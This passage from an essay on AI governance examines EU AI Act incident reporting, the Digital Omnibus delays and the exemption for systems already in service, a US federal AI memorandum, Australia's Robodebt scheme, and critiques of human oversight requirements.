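A provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. A narrower reporting duty applies to AI systems that are medical devices, because separate EU law already covers deaths and injuries involving them.

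These limits are strict, but they begin only when somebody suspects the system. Suppose the triage score is ten points too low for patients with kidney disease, and one of them dies after a long wait. Nobody suspects the software, because she was very ill and a nurse chose her category. A hospital that compares scores with outcomes might discover the fault and have to tell the provider and the authorities, but one that never does so has nothing to report. A regulator that waits for reports would therefore hear mostly from the more careful hospitals, so it also needs to ask for monitoring results from those that have reported no incidents.

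The authority's power to stop a system depends on the legal distinction between withdrawal and recall. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines a "withdrawal" as stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching customers, and a "recall" as taking it out of service where people already use it. Removing the triage score from a hospital that already uses it would therefore require a recall, because a withdrawal would only stop other hospitals from buying it.

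The Omnibus also changes who may act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, becomes solely responsible for supervising the providers of many systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company. It can demand access to a system, inspect premises and impose fines. National authorities generally keep responsibility for the organisations that use these systems. Suppose a firm screens job applicants with an agent made by the developer of its language model. A national authority could examine how the firm uses the agent, but if it suspected a fault in the agent itself, it would have to ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will. Having one supervisor can prevent contradictory orders from different countries, but a faulty agent could continue to wrongly reject applicants while the AI Office decides.

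### Two credit-scoring systems, one day apart

The Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. It did not postpone the duties to monitor and report in Articles 72 and 73, which are in another chapter. But those duties concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed, so in practice the duties probably cannot take full effect any earlier.

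Article 111 of the Act exempts systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly from that date on. The Act's bans, such as the one on certain kinds of manipulation, apply to these systems even without such a change.

Suppose two companies independently develop credit-scoring systems that use the same kinds of data and make the same mistakes. One goes into service at a bank on 1 December 2027, and the other at a different bank on 2 December.

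| What the AI Act requires | In service on 1 December | In service on 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| Provider designs the system for human oversight | No | Yes |
| Bank assigns competent overseers and keeps logs | No | Yes |
| Bank assesses the effect on fundamental rights before first use | No | Yes |
| Provider reports serious incidents | No | Yes |
| The same duties for copies sold in 2030, with the design unchanged | No | Yes |

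According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, the duty in the third row applies to private users of credit-scoring systems as well as public bodies. Data protection and consumer law still cover both banks, so an applicant rejected by the first bank has some protection. But she would have none of the protection in the table, although the two systems would have treated her identically.

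The exemption for AI systems in service before December 2027 applies to a system's "type and model", not to each copy. If one copy is lawfully in service before that date, the provider can go on selling others without meeting the new requirements, provided the design stays the same. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same interpretation. A provider therefore has a strong reason to get one customer before that date, even if the system would benefit from another six months of testing.

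The company with the exempt system also has a reason not to change its design. Suppose the system underestimates the income of self-employed people. Correcting this would cost the company €50,000 and earn it €200,000 in extra business, so it would normally go ahead. But if the correction counts as a significant change, the company must also make the whole system comply with the Act. If that costs €400,000, the company would spend €450,000 in total and is better off leaving the fault in place. Its competitor has already paid to comply, so this expense would not deter it from making a similar correction.

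Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. The original Act's preamble treats the term as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider's first conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This test is hard to apply to an exempt system, which may never have had such an assessment. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count, while correcting a typing error on the screen would not. Retraining a scoring model on last year's customer data is much harder to classify, so a cautious company might avoid doing it.

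The test also depends on a system's design, whereas embedding mostly changes how people use it. The bed manager's use of the triage score and the loss of the second nurse make errors in the score more dangerous, but the provider has changed nothing, so the exemption would probably still apply.

### Why exempt old systems at all?

The EU had practical reasons for giving companies more time. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late, so companies could not easily redesign their products to meet them. Many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late too. Applying every rule at once to every system in use could also force organisations to switch off software they cannot yet work without, and the triage desk with one nurse would be among the worst affected.

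Supporters of the exemption can add that it should shrink by itself, because companies update their software and eventually change it significantly. This is plausible for chatbots and agents, whose providers often replace the underlying models. It is less convincing for a stable predictive score such as Epic's first sepsis model, which many organisations kept using long after its replacement came out.

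These are good arguments for a delay, but they do not justify an exemption with no end date. The EU did set an end date for the public sector. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody has changed the design. A welfare agency will have to make an old system comply within 32 months of the December 2027 date, while a private bank could keep using an unchanged one indefinitely. The bank's decisions may matter just as much to the people concerned, although they can try another bank, which they cannot do with a welfare agency.

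As a compromise, the law could have separated duties that require a new design from those that do not. A provider may need years to rebuild a system so that overseers can understand its output, but it could start reporting deaths the next day. As the law stands, neither duty applies until the system changes significantly. This makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, because faults would be easiest to demonstrate in the systems with the longest record of use, yet the users of those systems have the least obligation to produce the evidence.

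### The American rule: comply or stop

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. These are systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place, including testing before use, an assessment of the likely impact, continued monitoring, training for operators, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system.

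The rule has no general exemption for systems already in service, so an agency could not avoid it by deploying a system early or by leaving an old one unrepaired. But it is much narrower than the AI Act. It binds federal agencies but not private companies, and excludes national security systems, so it would not have covered the Pentagon's use of Claude on its classified networks.

The main weakness is that agencies largely supervise themselves. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The second condition is easier to meet when a system is embedded. If a benefits office has dismissed the staff who used to assess claims by hand, it can truthfully say that stopping the software would halt payments. A better-prepared office that had kept a manual fallback would find it harder to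 get a waiver.

Agencies must track their waivers and report them to the Office of Management and Budget, so outsiders have something to examine. But a low number of waivers would be weak evidence that agencies met the April 2026 deadline properly, because each agency also decides which of its systems count as high-impact. An auditor would also need to examine the systems an agency didn't classify as high-impact and find out what happened to any it discontinued. Stopping an unused pilot would satisfy the memorandum without showing that the agency could stop a system it depended on.

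### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how outside bodies can repeatedly find fault with a system and still fail to stop it. From 2016 to 2019 the government used the scheme, which was automated but did not use machine learning, to reclaim supposed welfare overpayments. It compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency, Centrelink, with their income in tax records.

The main fault was that the system spread people's income evenly over time. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in half a year of work, then claimed benefits for the other half and truthfully reported no income. The system would divide A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each, including those when she had no job. It would then calculate a debt, and she would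 have to find old payslips to disprove it.

Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debts. The EDPS writes that many processed them without a proper review, because internal policies and targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. In its view, staff had the power and understanding to override the system, at least in theory, but their workplace did not encourage them to.

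In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not change its method or appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where a published ruling would have been harder to ignore. Each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case, and the system kept sending notices to others.

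The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also examined the scheme in 2017. His report recommended clearer letters and fairer treatment but did not settle whether averaging was lawful. Ministers could then point to an independent review that had not called for the scheme to end. A Royal Commission later found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman's office during its investigation.

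The Robodebt scheme continued partly because the government had already counted the expected savings in its budget, so stopping would have left a gap to fill. This is another form of dependency, and it can arise even where staff don't need the software. The scheme's central method ended only in November 2019, when a case supported by legal aid lawyers reached the Federal Court and the government conceded that the debt at issue was invalid. In 2023 the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

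No outside body could stop the method on its own. The tribunal could cancel individual debts but not the method used to calculate them. The Ombudsman could investigate the method but could only recommend changes, and relied on the departments for information. The court could decide the legal question, but only if somebody sued and the government did not settle first. More transparency about the calculation would have helped, though the tribunal understood it well enough by 2017. A rule requiring the agency to review its method after losing several similar cases might have helped more.

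The AI Act might not have covered such a scheme, because it defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output, and dividing a total by 26 hardly fits that definition. A regulator that looks only for AI could therefore miss a simple program that does just as much harm once an organisation has built its work and budget around it.

### Can a human reviewer make a bad system look safe?

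Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies that called for such oversight. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make matters worse by giving faulty systems undeserved legitimacy. An agency can answer critics by saying that a person makes the final decision, then blame that person if the decision is wrong and keep using the system.

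The EDPS gives two supporting examples. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. In an experiment with 1,400 professionals by the European Commission's research centre, those making hiring and lending decisions were no more likely to follow a fair AI system's recommendations than an unfair one's. All of their decisions would have met a requirement for human review, but they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness.

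Green's first claim is too strong if it means that oversight never works. The call screeners at the Pennsylvania child-welfare hotline, for example, departed from faulty scores more often than from correct ones. Gaube and colleagues share Green's worry about an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so. They propose designing oversight better and judging it by whether it reduces harm.

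The criticism that human oversight legitimises faulty systems applies less to the AI Act than to a rule that only requires a person at the end of a process. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to be accurate and their providers to manage risks, so a provider cannot lawfully use Article 14, the human oversight requirement, to excuse a defective product. The EDPS likewise treats human oversight as one safeguard among several and not as a substitute for a sound system.

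The Act could still fall short on some of the four conditions for effective oversight set out by Sterz and colleagues, whose work Faas and colleagues also used. Article 14 deals directly with two of them, a means of intervening and enough information to know when to do so. Article 26 requires the deployer to give overseers the necessary authority. But the law has much less influence over whether overseers want to find errors or have the time. A bank could give a well-trained reviewer every legal power and still expect her to clear 300 applications a day. The EDPS wants organisations to provide enough time for review and to protect people who override a system from bad consequences at work. A regulator can check both, for example by comparing the reviewer's caseload with how long a careful review takes.

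Green proposes requiring government agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then have a say in whether to approve its use. This is more demanding than naming a reviewer, and it might have stopped Robodebt. But evidence that nurses catch errors in the first month does not show that they still will after two years of mostly correct scores. Agencies would therefore have to repeat the tests, for instance by planting errors, and could lose approval if the results got worse.

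### Can more rules mean less control?

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that as AI becomes more complex and regulation grows, an organisation may look better governed while losing control of its systems. It may gain committees, policies and audits, yet become slower to correct a system or stop it.

Frimpong describes four ways this could happen. Authority fragments as compliance, legal, security and technical departments each take part of the job. The organisation adds symbolic bodies, such as an ethics committee that cannot veto anything. Control moves to outside suppliers, although the organisation remains accountable for the results. Authority becomes paralysed as procedures restrict the people who would have to intervene. At the triage desk, a manager who could once switch off the score herself might now need four departments to agree, two of which meet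 monthly.

The paper is conceptual, and Frimpong neither tests the argument nor claims that it applies everywhere. Some of the cases already described fit parts of it. At Moody's, nobody was responsible for the whole rating. In Poland, some managers banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, which weakened the control that advisers were supposed to have. But the pressure on those managers came from inside the employment service, and the problem at Moody's arose without any AI regulation.

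The causal claim is also doubtful when AI comes from outside suppliers. Hospitals buy AI from their records companies because it is convenient, and would do so even without an AI law. Regulation may even give hospitals back some control, because the AI Act requires providers to supply instructions and design systems that customers can oversee. Formal demands can also produce useful knowledge. To be sure of removing Claude, the Pentagon had to order its contractors to report how much they relied on it.

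Robodebt counts partly against the hypothesis. Lawyers, a tribunal and an ombudsman all looked at the scheme, and their efforts were poorly coordinated, as Frimpong would predict. But ministers and senior officials still controlled the scheme and could have stopped the income averaging at any time. Fewer rules would only have made it easier for them to continue.

Frimpong's concern is most useful as a warning about how regulators ask for proof. Organisations will produce documents if that is what regulators reward. If regulators instead ask a hospital to show how quickly it could suspend the triage score, who would give the order and when staff last practised working without it, the hospital has to establish who is in charge. The Omnibus tries to reduce duplicated paperwork, for example by letting companies meet some of the Act's requirements through their existing quality checks, but less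 paperwork does not by itself give anyone the authority to act.

The AI Act's transition date may eventually allow a test of the hypothesis. From December 2027, similar systems will be in use with and without the new duties, so researchers could compare how long organisations take to correct a known fault or switch a system off. If it is right, organisations using the regulated systems should be slower. The comparison would need care, because companies that hurried to beat the deadline may differ from the rest, and the exemption gives them a separate reason to delay repairs.
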